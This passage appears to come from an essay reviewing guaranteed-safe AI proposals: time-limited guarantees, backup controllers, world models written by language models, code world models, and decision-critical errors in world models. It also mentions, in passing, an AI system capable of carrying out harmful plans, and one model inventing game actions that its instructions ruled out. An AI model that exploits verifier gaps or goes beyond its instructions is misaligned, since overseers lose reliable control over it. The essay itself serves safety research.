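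Ammann suggests shorter guarantees, after which the system must pass a new verification or stop. For a 99% guarantee over ten minutes, the model can be wrong on about one step in 60,000. A day contains 144 such periods. If the model has a 1% chance of error in each, and errors in different periods are independent, the chance of at least one error in the day is about 76%. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they reduce the daily risk only if engineers or monitors correct the model between periods.

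In another design that Ammann describes, the verifier proves only that a simpler backup controller could still recover after the next few steps, not that the advanced AI system will always be safe. For the braking car, the backup would need to be able to stop before the obstacle from any position the car could reach in that time. The prediction then covers a shorter period, but the engineers still need to know how well the backup can brake.

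Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that if an AI system is powerful enough to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not seem to follow. The AI system could succeed with a model of its own plan, correcting it along the way, while the verifier needs a model that covers every harmful outcome. The AI system's model could also be a black box, which the proposal tries to avoid.

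### World models written by language models

Ammann expects AI to make world models much cheaper to build. One way is to have a language model (a neural network that generates text and code) turn a written description into a formal model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these formal models represent the situations they are supposed to describe.

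The researchers used partially observable stochastic games as the formal language. Such a game lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of each next state and what each player can observe. The part of the study with the clearest answers used nine simple games, each with a reference version written by the researchers. Five language models each received a description of every game three times, which produced 135 world models. The researchers set the language models to their least random setting and turned off extended reasoning, so the results may underestimate what the language models can do.

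A mechanical audit checked that each world model ran, that its probabilities added up to one, and that its states and endings were consistent. Of the 135 world models, 134 passed.

The researchers then compared each world model with its reference. A program matched players, states and actions regardless of their names and followed both games for up to three moves. It calculated coverage $C$, the share of the reference's structure that the world model reproduced, and precision $P$, the share of the world model's structure that the reference supported. It combined them as

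$$F_1 = \frac{2CP}{C+P}$$

A world model with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores only 0.32, because a low value of either lowers the score. The 134 valid world models averaged 0.366, and 28 matched the reference exactly.

| Language model | Average coverage | Average precision | Average $F_1$ | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
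| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |

In one game, players could choose between two bids. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four, although the instructions ruled out invented amounts. This version had 101 states, passed the audit and scored 0.04. A planner using it would look for the best strategy in a different game.

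Passing the audit provides almost no evidence that a world model is faithful. All 28 exact matches passed, but so did 106 of the 107 others. Passing therefore raises the probability of an exact match only from 20.7% to 20.9%. All 135 world models also passed a separate checklist of expected content, so the checklist could not distinguish exact matches from the others.

However, a low score does not show that a world model is unsafe. The same game can have several reasonable formal versions, and the comparison penalises a model that splits one state into two. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure whether the differences changed which plans a planner would choose.

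The score also counts additions and omissions equally, although they affect a safety proof differently. Including an impossible skid in a model of the braking car makes the proof harder but keeps it sound, while omitting a real skid may allow a proof that the car is safe when it could crash. Inventing an action for the car itself is also dangerous, since the plan might rely on a brake that doesn't exist. For safety, engineers would therefore want a separate count of missing outcomes and invented controls.

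The study found omissions mainly in its 11 open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, where four of the five language models left out much of the expected structure. In 14 other scenarios, the researchers generated each world model with and without a country's name. Adding the name lowered the structural score for four language models, by up to 0.14, but hardly changed the checklist score. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the researchers made only one attempt per condition. Even on the games, where they made each request three times, only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game gave an exact match every time.

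### Readable programs and learned models

A person can at least read a world model written as a program. If the formula for stopping distance has no term for water on the road, a brake engineer may notice. If a learned model leaves out the effect of water, no single weight shows the omission, so the engineer has to find it by testing.

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) argue for using programs as world models. In their framework, OpenWorld, a language model writes a simulator from rules stated in ordinary language. OpenWorld accepts the simulator if it runs and keeps stated conditions true on a set of test cases. A second language model can also review it.

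They tried this on three small simulated worlds whose correct rules they had programmed, including one about patients waiting for treatment. The accepted programs exactly reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one step at a time completed none. A small neural network trained on 10,000 examples got every answer wrong on inputs ten times outside its training range, while the programs got them all right.

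A correct program has the advantage over long runs because it has no errors to accumulate. A predictor that is right on 95% of steps, with independent errors, has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. But the comparison favours programs, because someone already knew the rules and could write them down. If the rules for the braking car leave out wet roads, the program will make the same mistake whenever the road is wet.

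Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that their checks certify working code that respects the stated conditions, but not that the code follows the right rules. With a weaker language model, the checks accepted every program, although none was correct in all its branches. They limit their claims to worlds that people can describe in symbols, and leave camera images to learned models. They say any remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, where a real machine is hardest to describe.

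*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a robot that would learn a model of its surroundings and keep estimating how far the model differs from them in each place. When the robot encountered an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a small program to describe it, and a verifier would check the program and return any counterexamples.

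His example is a delivery robot that finds a shortcut through a warehouse. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. This is the right response because the verifier can find a contradiction between the program and its specification, but if both omit the forklifts, only observation can reveal them. However, the paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

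### From accurate predictions to safe actions

The forklift would barely affect the model's average accuracy, because the robot rarely uses the shortcut. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews 163 works on how such errors lead to harm. It traces errors through six stages: observations, memory, prediction, planning, action and later learning. A robot might forget an obstacle that has passed out of view, predict a clear path, choose it and then react too late to stop. Improving the prediction stage would not help if the robot had already forgotten the obstacle.

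To connect prediction with behaviour, they define a decision-critical error as one that changes a safety-relevant decision. Let $G(M,z,\mathcal{A})$ list the decisions that follow from model $M$ in state $z$, such as which plans in the set $\mathcal{A}$ are safe. With $M$ as the reference and $M'$ as the model under test, the error is decision-critical if

$$G(M,z,\mathcal{A}) \ne G(M',z,\mathcal{A})$$

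Suppose the braking car is 40 m from an obstacle. It stops after 36.2 m if it brakes now and after 40.2 m if it waits 0.2 seconds. A model that understates both distances by 0.3 m wrongly predicts that the car can wait and still stop in time, so its error is decision-critical. A model that overstates both by 3 m has a larger error, but that error is not decision-critical because the model still correctly predicts that the car will stop in time only if it brakes now.

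Planning can also turn a rare error into a likely one. A model might judge 99.9% of random plans correctly but give the highest scores to the other 0.1%, all of which are dangerous. A planner that compares 5,000 random plans will then find about five dangerous ones and choose one of them, so the model will almost always be wrong about the plan the car carries out. Wang and colleagues make the same point about uncertainty estimates, which can be right on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects.

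The review separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about its plans, its executed behaviour and its long-term operation, because success at one level does not establish success at the next. For example, OccWorld predicts which parts of the space around a car will be occupied. Its developers tested those predictions and the routes planned from them on recorded data, which does not show that a car using it would drive safely. The review also reports that few studies trace a prediction all the way to its consequences.

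Ammann's closest example of a real-world test is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulator fitted to data and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simplification worked well enough for the robot to compete with people. This is good evidence that a useful model can leave out most of the physics, but the model had no certified limit on its error, and the stakes were low because misjudging a ball only loses a point.

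ARIA, the British government research agency where Dalrymple was working when the proposal appeared, funds research on guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. A project there could test the proposal's central claim by publishing a world model's error limits for a real system, such as a warehouse robot, before measuring how the system behaves. The measurements should cover the system's behaviour under plans that the AI chose itself, because those are most likely to exploit the model's mistakes.
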